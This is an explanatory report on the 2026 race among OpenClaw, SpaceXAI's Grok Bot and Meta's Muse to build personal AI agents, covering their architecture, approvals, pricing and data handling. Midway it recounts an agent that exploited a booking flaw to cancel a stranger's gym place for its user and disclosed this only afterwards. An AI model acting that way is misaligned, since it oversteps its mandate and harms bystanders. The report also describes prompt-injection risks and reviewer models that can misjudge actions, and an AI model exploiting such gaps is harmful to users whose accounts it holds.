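# The 2026 race to build a personal AI agent: OpenAI, Meta, Apple and SpaceXAI

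## What a personal AI agent is and how the race began

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in one person's accounts and apps on their behalf, instead of only answering questions. It might find a receipt in a mailbox, move a meeting, fill in a booking form or write to somebody in its user's name. Between August and October 2026, four large companies each released such an agent or turned an older assistant into one. SpaceXAI, the AI business formed when Elon Musk's xAI merged into SpaceX, released Grok Bot. Meta released Muse, Apple rebuilt Siri, and OpenAI added always-on agents called dots to ChatGPT.

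The idea had become popular the winter before with OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Anyone can read its code and manuals, which makes it useful for studying how a personal agent works.

### Chatbots, voice assistants and agents

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to the text it receives. A plain chatbot can't look up which iPad you bought your father last year, so it can only guess or explain how to search your email. An agent uses the same kind of model but surrounds it with different software, which developers call a harness. The harness gives the model a set of tools, such as searching email, opening a web page or sending a message. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a structured request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, returns the result and calls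 the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

The older voice assistants could also act, within narrow limits. According to Built In's *31 Popular AI Assistants*, Siri could identify a song, add an event to a calendar or give driving directions. But these assistants stored little about the user beyond a name, a home address and perhaps a few family members. Contrary Research's *The State of AI Assistants* reports that they did not remember preferences or relationships from one conversation to the next, even though they often had access to the user's messages and email on the same device.

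Technology companies have been promising a better digital assistant for almost forty years. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (1 September 2026), the technology columnist Siegler traces that promise from Apple's "Knowledge Navigator" concept video through Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana. Siegler attributes the repeated failures mainly to technology that could get through a demonstration or two but broke on nearly everything else.

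### One request, followed through OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, and the user messages it through an app such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to Claude, one of OpenAI's models, or a model on the same machine. When OpenClaw's team announced version 2.0 in August 2026, they gave an example of the requests they have in mind. A user's brother asks over iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent that the brother has just written and asks it to find the answer and send it to him, instead of looking for the receipt.

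The request then goes through a cycle that *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's technical documentation, describes. The gateway, a program that runs constantly in the background, receives the message and identifies its conversation. Each conversation runs one turn at a time, so a quick follow-up message cannot start a competing attempt at the same job.

Next, OpenClaw assembles the text that the model will see, including the project's base instructions, short guides to particular tasks (which OpenClaw calls skills), the conversation so far and the agent's memory. The memory is a set of notes kept between conversations in ordinary text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one file holds the user's preferences and relationships, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and both load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes hold the rest, and the agent searches them when it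 needs to. The model can tell whom "my brother" means only if the brother's name and number are in these notes or an earlier message. The model rereads its notes and does not learn from its user by changing its internal weights, which *OpenClaw Architecture*, from the newsletter The Agent Stack, treats as one of the most important things for newcomers to grasp.

Before replying to the user, the model writes a request to search the mailbox for an Apple receipt. OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form, lets any add-on that the owner has set up as a guard block it, and runs the search if none does. The search goes through a connector, an authorised link between an agent and another service such as a mailbox or a calendar. If the receipt existed only on a shop's website that had no connector, an agent could fall back on computer use, which means operating software through its screen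 by clicking and typing.

The receipt comes back as text, and OpenClaw calls the model a second time. The model can now read the product name and request the tool that sends an iMessage. If the search had found nothing, the model might have tried other search terms first. An agent differs from an ordinary automation script in that nobody specifies the steps, here one search and one message, in advance.

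Once the message is sent, the tool returns a confirmation and the agent reports back. Much of the documentation covers this last stage. If the tools finish but the model writes no answer, OpenClaw can call it once more, without tools, to write one. If a tool failed and no retry succeeded, OpenClaw instructs the model to report the failure and not to claim success. If the model still produces nothing, the user gets a short notice saying so. After a malformed tool call, the run resumes automatically only if no earlier failure could have had an effect, such as partly sending a message. These rules are sensible, but they mostly concern whether a tool ran. Finding the right iPad still depends on how the model reads the receipt. If the family bought two, the agent could send the wrong answer and still receive a confirmation.

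In the announcement, the agent messages the brother without asking the user to confirm anything after the initial request: "The Claw just does it." A more cautious user would want the agent to stop and ask for approval first. Telling it to "always check with me before you send anything" does not reliably ensure this, because the instruction is stored in a memory file and, according to OpenClaw's own guidance, memory "does not enforce policy". The model may well follow the instruction, but to enforce a stop the owner has to use the approval settings in the surrounding software or a sandbox, which limits what the agent can access.

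### How an agent acts unprompted

People also describe these agents as proactive, meaning that they can start a task or send a message without anyone asking at that moment. OpenClaw does this mainly with a timer. Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login), the software sends the model a standard message called a heartbeat, with instructions to read a checklist file, follow it strictly and ignore old tasks from earlier chats. The checklist might include checking the inbox for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software removes before the user sees it. Otherwise, the software sends the reply to the user as an alert.

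A heartbeat is therefore an ordinary turn started by a clock instead of a person. That is enough for the simplest use that OpenClaw's team suggests, an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. Each heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the whole conversation attached, or 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that comes to about 4.8 million tokens with the conversation attached, or at most 240,000 in fresh sessions, before the user has asked for anything.

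Proactivity may matter more for adoption than its mechanism suggests. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, argues that earlier assistants left people facing a blank page with a tool that could supposedly do everything, and that an agent that starts the conversation avoids this problem. Familiar messaging should also help. Both give people a reason to try a product, but Siegler adds that they will stay only if it remains useful.

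A timer works only while the computer running it is on. OpenClaw enthusiasts left a computer running at home, and Siegler wonders, half seriously, whether they were the reason Apple was selling out of Mac minis. The big companies can instead provide a cloud computer, a virtual machine on their servers with a browser and files, where an agent can work while the user's own devices are off. Muse runs on one in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This is much less trouble for the user, but it moves the agent's working files from the user's disk to the company's.

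### Why OpenClaw drew a crowd, and why most people stayed away

Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it became a sensation in late January 2026 after a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News mentioned the project. Around the same time, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents to post on and people to watch. *Agents Unleashed* shows a forum post from the period titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Stars are bookmarks, so the figure measures interest among GitHub users, not how many people were running the program.

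Accounts of why OpenClaw took off differ. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an essay from the United Nations University, calls it a rupture in the history of computing, like Linux, the first iPhone and ChatGPT, and the first autonomous agent to get out of laboratories and company pilot projects. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a readable implementation of the patterns that already powered serious AI agents. The tutorial's description fits the machinery better, since timers, text files and tool calls were not new. OpenClaw combined them to handle one person's mail and messages inside a chat app the person already used, free of charge and with a choice of models.

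Timing also helped OpenClaw. According to Siegler, talk turned quickly to agents after ChatGPT, but writing software, a more lucrative use, diverted attention from them. Anthropic's Claude Code found a large market among programmers and led to Cowork, the company's agent for a broader range of work. By the time OpenClaw appeared, the models already had a good deal of practice at long chains of tool use.

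OpenClaw was hard to use for anyone who was not a programmer. According to freeCodeCamp's guide, most people install it expecting a smarter chatbot and then find that they have a gateway process to run on their own machine. They had to connect a model, link a messaging app and make many configuration choices. OpenClaw runs the heartbeat by default but doesn't send the result to any outside channel, so a user who wants alerts on a phone must first name a destination. The project also changed quickly, with 106 releases in 230 days.

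OpenClaw's team set out to simplify installation with version 2.0. Users can now start with what they already have, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and do much of the setup by chatting with the agent. The work grew to more than 16,000 merged changes, roughly half of all those in the project's history, and the team went nearly seven weeks without a release.

Easier installation did little to solve the other problem, which is that a useful agent needs access to nearly everything. It reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and it can treat text in them as instructions from its user (prompt injection). In its security guidance from the spring, OpenClaw assumed one trusted operator for each installation and warned that the program offers no secure boundary between people who share an agent but distrust one another. Its current guide points owners to a security audit command,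 lists of permitted contacts and stricter configurations to copy, but owners have to set these up themselves. Version 2.0 still shipped with its sandbox off by default. Add-ons are another risk. Researchers at Cisco tested a skill by an outside developer and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who did not understand how to run a command line.

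An agent could cause harm without any attacker. In a case from August 2026, recounted by TechSpot, an Australian man asked his assistant, OpenClaw running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, to book him a morning slot at a gym. According to the assistant's report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it discovered that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the head of the waiting list and found that "it actually went through", which moved its user from fourth place to third. The assistant reported this candidly but only afterwards, and only an approval step beforehand would have helped the person who lost a place.

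Siegler wrote of this first phase that people "fall in love with great movements but end up marrying great products", and he considered OpenClaw a movement.

### From OpenClaw to the autumn releases

Several companies first tried to buy or build their way in around OpenClaw. Meta moved to acquire Manus, an agent start-up, until, in Siegler's words, "China had other plans". It did get Moltbook, as 9to5Mac's *Meta just bought Moltbook, the social network for AI bots* reported. Nvidia put out NemoClaw, a layer on top of OpenClaw that was meant to deal with its security problems. Their own products took longer:

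- 24 November 2025: Steinberger published the program as Warelay. It later became Clawdbot, then Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days after that.
- Mid-January 2026: Anthropic's Cowork went viral, one of the items in Axios' *6 signs the AI race just entered a new phase* (2026).
- 14 February: Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and a non-profit foundation to look after OpenClaw.
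- March: Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing security.
- 8 June: Apple showed the rebuilt Siri at its developer conference and scheduled it for September as part of iOS 27, by the account in AI Tool Briefing's *Apple WWDC 2026*.
- 9 July: OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a desktop agent that connects to the user's apps and produces finished documents, according to Anuma's *This Week in AI*.
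- 11 August: SpaceXAI released Grok Bot in beta. In the same week both SpaceXAI and Meta brought out new models that put them back in contention with the leaders on performance or price, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported.
- 21 August: the journalist Heath (2026), in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing*, described social feeds full of Grok Bot and of Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from a small start-up.
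- 30 August: the OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0.
- 8 September: Meta announced Muse, one day before Apple's iPhone event, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted.
- 29 September: OpenAI released dots.
- 21 October: Anthropic released Claude Duet, which sends reminders on its own initiative and keeps working on tasks in the background.

### One race or several

Axios described the contest on 20 September, nine days before dots. According to ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a machine-written summary of the Axios article of the same name, a race in consumer agents had broken out quickly, and the products had moved beyond conversation to shopping, making phone calls and managing calendars. The contenders were Instinct, Grok Bot, Muse and the new Siri, with OpenAI present mainly through its hiring of Steinberger. They were competing to become what the summary calls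 a person's "default agent", and the winner would hold a very large amount of information about that person.

In *AI助理争夺战* ("The battle over AI assistants"), 轻斟浅醉Violet (2026) introduces a Chinese video programme about Instinct, Muse and Grok Bot by observing that these three quite different products are all meant to get users into the habit of going to the agent first whenever they have something to get done. In Stratechery's *Digital Assistants*, the analyst Ben Thompson calls providing agents "tech's biggest prize". He argues that apps were only ever a means to an end, and that a company that supplies the agent can stand between people and every app they use.

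If that is right, it makes sense to speak of one race, because a person needs only one default. But the products started out with different purposes. Siegler noted at the beginning of September that Grok Bot, despite its consumer look, was still mainly for tasks at work, while Instinct was aimed at private life. The same person could therefore use both.

Siegler also doubted that the habit would form. The column cites launches, valuations and investor excitement as evidence of a race, but gives no figures for how many people rely on an agent from week to week. Its test case is travel, which companies have used as an example for decades. An agent can do the research, but booking is "a minefield of options and edge cases", and most people take too few trips in a year for it to become routine. Siegler expected the first successes to be light, playful tasks, with people handing over their to-do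 lists gradually.

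## SpaceXAI's Grok Bot

SpaceXAI released Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026 as an app for desktop computers and the iPhone, separate from the Grok chatbot. Users create one or more agents, called Bots, and send them work by text message. The launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026), gives examples from the company's own offices, where one Bot updated customer records from sales call notes and another processed invoices received in Gmail.

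Grok Bot relies heavily on Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. Users sign in with a Cursor account, the Bots work on computers in Cursor's cloud, and Cursor's terms and privacy settings apply. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. In *Grok Bot brings always-on AI agents to your Mac and iPhone*, the technology writer KNTS called Grok Bot the first big product of the tie-up. SpaceX's AI business goes by SpaceXSI on its newer pages.

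### A job from start to finish

SpaceXAI's early documentation, *Grok Bot*, includes a sample first job for a salesperson. The Bot has to fetch the week's list of prospects from Salesforce and skip anyone already receiving a series of sales messages. It then has to research the top five accounts across the web, Slack and two data services, find contacts, and leave LinkedIn and email drafts by the next morning.

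Setup takes a few minutes. The user picks a name, shape and colour for the Bot, then describes its job, sources and limits in the first message. The name has no effect on how the Bot behaves, according to Copes's practical guide, *A deep dive into Grok Bot*.

The app sends the request to Cursor's servers, which choose a model; users can't choose it themselves. According to SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions*, the model may be one of the company's or another provider's, and it can change from one request to the next. The model works through a cloud computer, which has a command line.

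The Bot can use connectors for Salesforce and Slack, which the user adds from a marketplace in the app. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security*, Cursor keeps the connectors' access tokens on its own servers, so the model receives only the results. If a data service has no connector, the Bot falls back on computer use. SpaceXAI recommends connectors wherever they exist because they are more reliable. Copes adds that they use less of the user's allowance, since one call replaces a chain of screenshots, clicks and retries.

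If a website demands a passkey or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated visitors out), the Bot hands its screen to the user, who completes that step and hands it back. Some sites block cloud computers altogether, but since 22 September users have been able to route the Bots' web traffic through their own desktop, so that it appears to come from a home or office connection. If neither workaround is needed, the user can watch the clicks live or close the laptop.

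By morning the drafts should be ready for the user to review. SpaceXAI emphasizes that a Bot finishes the work in the actual tool, not in a chat window. But a draft can look finished and still be addressed to the wrong contact, and Copes warns that a click can look fine on screen even when the website's server has rejected it. The guide recommends having the Bot save proof as it works, such as links, screenshots and confirmation numbers.

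### Several Bots, and jobs that repeat

The salesperson could also have one Bot do the research and another write the messages. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, so the second can open the file the first saved. Each has its own screen, which lets them work at the same time, and they can message each other directly or in a group chat. SpaceXAI's employees often put a "chief of staff" Bot in charge of specialist Bots for the inbox, expenses or recruiting. In one of the company's examples, an engineering Bot reproduces a bug, files a ticket and passes the repair to a debugging Bot.

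A user can teach a Bot a procedure by demonstrating it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, the Bot at launch followed along once and saved the steps as a routine, which it could run again on demand or on a schedule. In the current version, "Teach a task" records up to ten minutes of work in the browser, and the Bot turns the recording into a draft skill, a set of instructions that the user can correct and test. A separate routine assigns the work to one Bot and sets it to run at fixed times or after an event such as a new email.

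A demonstration leaves out whatever the person doing it takes for granted. Copes relays an example from Lauren Tan, who works on Grok Bot, of a small business that takes bookings. The owner knows which services run long, which employee can do each one and when to leave a gap between appointments. None of this is visible when someone fills in a booking form, so the owner has to explain it separately.

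### One computer for every Bot

Each Grok Bot user gets one computer, according to the technical documentation. SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* says that all of a user's Bots share its files, browser cookies, signed-in sessions and command-line credentials. Connectors also work across the whole account. Some other descriptions are wrong on this point. KNTS wrote of a fleet of cloud machines for every user, and SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) describes each Bot as having its own computer.

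SpaceXAI warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary, because Bots with different names, jobs and chat histories still share website logins. Suppose someone creates one Bot to look after the household's money and another to answer enquiries from strangers. Once the user signs in to a broker's website for the first Bot, the second can open the same website, already signed in. If a hostile email then misled the second Bot (an attack called prompt injection), that Bot would have access to the broker's account.

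Each Bot keeps its conversation and most of its memory separate, but all the Bots share a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. Deleting a Bot removes its profile, conversation and routines but can leave its files and logins on the computer. To withdraw access, the user has to sign out of the website on that computer, or uninstall the connector and revoke its permission at the service.

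Bots can easily pass work to each other because they share one computer, and giving each a separate machine would mean signing in again every time. As a partial remedy, Copes recommends giving the Bots a dedicated mailbox or service account with as few permissions as possible. This limits the damage within that service, but every Bot can still use the account.

Colleagues can also share a single Bot through Team Bots, which the company launched on 28 September. Each person's conversations stay private, according to SpaceXAI's *Team Bots* (2026), but the apps, secrets and files that the owner adds work in every colleague's chat.

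### What a Bot may do unasked

By default, a second AI model called Auto Review checks a Bot's actions before they run, and most then run without the user's approval, according to SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, as updated on 23 November 2026. When Auto Review requires approval, a card in the chat shows the proposed action, and the user can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. Users can also write up to 20 rules for actions that need approval and 20 for actions that don't. If two rules conflict, the Bot asks for approval.

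Some actions have their own defaults:

| Action | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Email from the Bot's own address, requested in chat | Goes out once Auto Review allows it |
| Email from the same address, started by a routine or an incoming message | Waits as a draft until the user presses Send |
| Forwarded email, or one with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read | Waits for approval |
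| Payment with a card saved in the app | Goes through without a separate approval |
| Command on the user's own computer | Needs approval each time |
| Phone call to another person | Starts only after the user presses Call |

Copes found that SpaceXAI promises, both in its list of changes for 26 October and on a screen in the app, that the user still approves every purchase. This contradicts the documentation, so the rule on payments is unclear. Not saving a card, as Copes advises, is the safer choice. Stripe's Link service, which also works with Grok Bot, issues a one-time card for each purchase after the user has approved the shop, the items and the total.

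SpaceXAI has been reducing how often Bots interrupt users. In the October version of SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, Bots had to hand over the screen for passwords and payment confirmations, and approval cards from background work expired after about ten minutes. By late November, Bots could fill in saved passwords without revealing them to the model, and the approval cards lasted 30 minutes. Saved payment cards are less protected than saved passwords because the model can see the card number and security code in the app's own chats.

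Auto Review relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. A Bot can also write to its memory and change most settings without a review. If a user switches Auto Review off, the Bot runs actions unchecked and ignores the user's own rules. Copes points out that for someone who has connected Apple Home on an iPhone, those actions include operating door locks and garage doors.

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make customers responsible for everything a Bot does, intended or not, unless the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. The terms describe the approval controls as "aids only" and require appropriate human review before a Bot moves money, deletes data or contacts outsiders. Yet in SpaceXAI's launch post, one of its salespeople describes showing a Bot a workflow once and now trusting it "to run forever", without checking the work.

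### What Cursor stores, and whether it trains on it

Grok Bot requires cloud storage because it keeps its logins and files between jobs. Cursor may keep the user's files, browser sessions, credentials, memory and routines. Each user's cloud computer is in the United States. It hibernates when idle but keeps all its data.

The account's settings determine whether any of this is used for training. If a team turns on Cursor's Privacy Mode, Cursor does not train on its data, and outside model providers do not keep prompts or answers unless their abuse filters flag them. For individuals, SpaceXAI refers to a training opt-out in the Cursor account. Users have to opt out themselves, so it would be sensible to check the setting before connecting a mailbox. To remove everything, they have to delete the whole Cursor account, including its chat history, and the company promises to remove the data within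 30 days.

In July, a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI deleted the data, but developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A month later, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) criticized the launch materials for not explaining how Grok Bot would handle credentials, record actions or delete its memory. The current documentation covers much of this, but only Enterprise customers can have their Bots' actions recorded, and recording is off by default.

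In *Grok Bot*, the software developer Tsai (2026) does not trust xAI or Meta with personal data, but expects most people "will throw caution to the wind in order to get results".

### Prices and access

At first, only expensive subscriptions included Grok Bot. KNTS lists launch prices of $300 a month for SuperGrok Heavy, $200 for Cursor Ultra and $120 per user for Cursor Teams Premium. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced the first expansion ten days later, and SpaceXAI's index of announcements dates several later ones. The Teams Standard price comes from eesel AI's *Grok Bot pricing 2026*.

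| Date in 2026 | Who could use Grok Bot |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium |
| 21 August | Also SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and Cursor Teams Standard ($40 per user); a limited trial for everyone else |
| 26 August | Also the basic SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans |
| 3 September | Also Enterprise customers, with two free weeks |
| 12 October | New plan, The X Subscription, covering Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X; its Premium, Super and Ultra levels include Grok Bot, while Free and Plus do not |
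| 2 November | Version 1.0 ends the beta; only Team and Enterprise customers get Team Bots, while Ultra subscribers can, like them, send a Bot to meetings |

Existing customers can stay on their old Cursor plans, which still include Grok Bot. By November they could also get access by linking an X Premium+ subscription. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, customers with two subscriptions pay for both, but Grok Bot uses only the larger weekly allowance.

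At launch, Grok Bot had its own allowance, separate from a user's Grok and Cursor usage. The October plan, The X Subscription, changed the prices and also made all three draw on one weekly pool, so a long job for a Bot can leave a programmer with less for writing code. Usage beyond the pool comes out of prepaid credit.

The free trial is a single credit that lasts at most seven days, and one large task can use all of it. Copes found that quite a few people replying to the company's announcement of wider access were reaching their limits sooner than expected.

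### What happened when people tried it

The earliest praise for Grok Bot deserves some caution. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* concluded from posts on X that SpaceXAI had given people early access and, "not surprisingly", got glowing reviews. The testimonials in the launch post come from SpaceXAI's own employees. A September claim that Grok Bot found more than $100,000 in savings when given access to the company's spending, contracts and usage data also comes from its employees.

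*OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes five days of using Grok Bot on a Cursor Pro+ account. McAteer connected X by signing in through a browser, then asked for a daily news brief based on past posts and interests. A second Bot, connected to the customer-support service Freshdesk, checked for new tickets every fifteen minutes. Grok Bot also combined McAteer's work and personal calendars into a single view of the day, which McAteer, who has a job and two young children, found useful.

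The most elaborate experiment was a Bot that hands programming work to other agents. McAteer told it to send visual design to Anthropic's Claude Code, debugging to OpenAI's Codex and simpler tasks to Grok Build. McAteer could then delegate a coding task without choosing a tool each time.

McAteer thought the real novelty was the easy setup, and compared Grok Bot to unboxing a MacBook and OpenClaw to running Linux. OpenClaw 2.0, released that week, had already narrowed the gap, though its users still had to choose and run the computer themselves.

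Copes built a Bot called Blog Pulse to review a website every day. Its instructions were to confirm that the scheduled post had appeared, compare yesterday's visitors with the average of the previous seven days, list the most popular pages, check that the latest site update had gone through, and link every claim to a source. It could not publish or send anything without approval. As an example of a correction after the first run, the guide suggests comparing each day with the same weekday in the previous four weeks, because weekend traffic is always lower. The original instruction would have produced a false alarm every Saturday, even if the Bot had followed it perfectly.

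McAteer and Copes are comfortable with software and were testing jobs they had designed themselves. Their accounts are good evidence that Grok Bot is easier to set up than OpenClaw was, but they provide much less evidence about how often it gets an ordinary person's errand right.

### Did it begin as a workplace tool?

People disagree about where Grok Bot came from. In one of two posts Tsai collected, Kun Chen was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team had built it and that it was renamed after the acquisition. In the other, John Bai, who worked on the character's design, recalled that it began as an exploration of an "ambient computer assistant", a helper with an expressive face that could also use the computer. SpaceXAI says it was an internal prototype that spread through the company as teams created Bots for sales, marketing, office operations and bug fixes.

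These accounts are compatible, because Bai describes an early idea that could have become a personal assistant, and SpaceXAI describes how people used the prototype. By the time outsiders could buy it, Grok Bot was a workplace tool. Its sample job was a sales task, two of the three eligible subscriptions were for software developers and their teams, and Cursor's terms still permit its use for a customer's "internal business purposes", even if the customer is an individual.

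Personal uses came soon afterwards. The announcement of 21 August included a Bot that looks for forgotten subscriptions and another that pursues refunds. In late September the company added read-only access to bank and investment accounts, and on 4 November it announced that Bots could make phone calls. In the company's demonstration, a Bot calls an internet provider, turns down a 10% discount and cancels the contract. By November the introduction to the Grok Bot documentation listed booking a dinner reservation alongside running a marketing campaign.

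SpaceXAI still prioritizes office use. Its *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) led with Bots that colleagues can share and bring into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. The new version can also notice unfinished work and offer to take it on. A headline from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, described this as AI colleagues starting to grab the work. SpaceXAI reported in September that the heaviest use among its business customers was outside engineering, so Grok Bot had spread beyond Cursor's programmers by then, but mainly to other people at work.

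## Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, four weeks after Grok Bot. Unlike Grok Bot at its launch, Muse was free and meant for anyone with a phone. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists sending an email, booking travel, selling a car for more money and lowering a bill as typical jobs. Muse can also plan for a long-term goal and work on it between conversations.

Users text Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. They can name it, give it an avatar and choose how it writes to them. At first only adults in the United States could sign up, as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse was available in Canada by late October and launched in the United Kingdom on 24 November. Subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month allow heavier use, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should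 be enough for "the vast majority of users".

### A weekend with OpenClaw

Muse grew out of OpenClaw. Early in 2026, Nat Friedman, a leader of Meta's AI work, suggested that his colleague Mona Sarantakos try the program. She spent a weekend setting it up on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and connecting it to her email, calendar and home automation. On Monday morning she found that, with very few instructions, it had gone through the week's notices from her children's schools and written a briefing on what was coming up.

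Sarantakos now leads the product. She told the story on Lenny's Podcast in November, and 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026) summarizes the interview in Chinese. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* likewise describes Muse as modelled on OpenClaw. Before the release, the press called the project Hatch, which is still Meta's internal name for Muse in its code, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a technical post by a Meta engineering vice-president. Meta's failed attempt to buy Manus may have made building its own agent more urgent, but Sarantakos traces Muse to the weekend experiment.

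The team took seven months to turn the experiment into a product. It first worked out what the product should be, and worried little about safety or reliability because only a few colleagues were using it. It then spent a long period on security, during which Meta's own testers attacked the system. Sarantakos says the industry's published benchmarks were not good enough for an agent that acts in people's accounts, so the team had to set its own standard. Over the summer, Meta's employees and some invited outsiders tried Muse. Sheasha admits that letting software run unattended with access to staff inboxes, calendars and a command line "didn't always work out as planned".

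The project was unusually informal for a company of Meta's size. Sarantakos recalls no formal project reviews; the team mostly brought whatever it had just built to a meeting and put it on somebody's phone. She also says that the team at first focused too much on how well Muse could carry out tasks, until Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told them that understanding the user's goals mattered more. This helps explain why Meta talks about goals so much. Wang began a post on X with the line "Most people never say what they want" and went on to mention people who would like to open a bakery or spend more time with their families. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) treats the post as a mission statement.

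### The model and its computer

At launch Muse ran on Muse Spark, one of Meta's Muse models. Meta had released version 1.3 six days earlier, and Wang said its improvements would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Sheasha writes that Meta prepared the model for this work by training it to use unfamiliar tools without examples, follow instructions over a long task, coordinate several agents and watch for prompt injection. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, a stronger model also intended for agents. Its uses include remembering details and working through complex tasks, according to Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

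Each user's cloud computer, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM, runs Linux and is powerful enough for Muse to write and run its own programs. Muse can also start helper agents on it and schedule jobs for later. Other users' agents cannot reach the machine.

Sheasha's post describes how Meta divided this computer in two. Muse's harness, its tools and the user's working files are in a sealed compartment, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell, while the stored passwords and the safety software are outside it. Meta designed the system assuming that somebody may already have misled the agent. Even a program that gains full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the machine.

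Two kinds of safety software run outside the cell. One is a set of separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other dangers. The other, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Sheasha still expects mistakes, though fewer and less damaging ones. Meta offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection against a single user.

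Meta built connectors for Instagram and Facebook, as well as for email and other outside services. Muse could, for example, turn a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list. It can also write its own connector if a service offers a suitable API. Users can chat with Muse in WhatsApp, but it can't read their other WhatsApp conversations, as the BBC's Zoe Kleinman found in November. The launch announcement does not mention Messenger.

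### Buying a set of shelves

The team was surprised that shopping became central to Muse, according to 凤凰网. Suppose a user needs shelves for an alcove and texts Muse the measurements and a budget. Muse receives the message on the user's cloud computer and opens shops' websites in the browser there. The user can watch it work or close the app. Every connection to the outside has to pass Sentinel, but looking at product pages carries little risk, so it should not normally need approval.

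If a shop requires an account, Muse can sign in without seeing the password. The computer keeps passwords, including any the user types into the browser, in protected storage outside the cell. Muse has to ask the user before it sends any message, such as an email to the seller about delivery, unless the user has already allowed that kind of message.

Once Muse has chosen the shelves, it stops again and asks for permission to buy them. If the user agrees, it can pay through Stripe's Link, as Grok Bot can. Link's one-time card hides the user's real card details from Muse, according to SiliconANGLE. The order then appears in a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

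Muse was the first agent to have Link's purchase protections. On eligible purchases, they cover lost or damaged goods and price drops, and they allow free returns. Free returns are particularly useful with an agent, which may well misread a measurement and order shelves that don't fit.

How often Muse asks for approval depends on the user's settings. People can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask about every small step, since people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Muse should therefore ask about sensitive actions and go ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

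This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in OpenClaw's memory file, because Muse can't override Sentinel. But Sentinel still has to decide which actions are sensitive. Meta describes Sentinel as an agent too, which suggests that an AI model makes at least some of those decisions, as in Grok Bot's Auto Review.

### What Meta may do with the data

Muse needs a lot of personal information to be useful. Meta set out these terms at launch:

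| Data | What happens to it | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and other connected accounts | Muse stores the data on the user's cloud computer | How much access Muse gets to each account, or whether it gets any |
| Passwords and payment details | Muse can use them but can't see them | Whether to provide them |
| Conversations with Muse | Meta may train its models on them | The user can opt out |
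| Facts that Muse has remembered | Muse uses them for suggestions, including unprompted ones | The user can tell Muse to forget specific things |
| Conversations and files, for advertising | Muse does not share them with Meta's ad systems | No setting needed |

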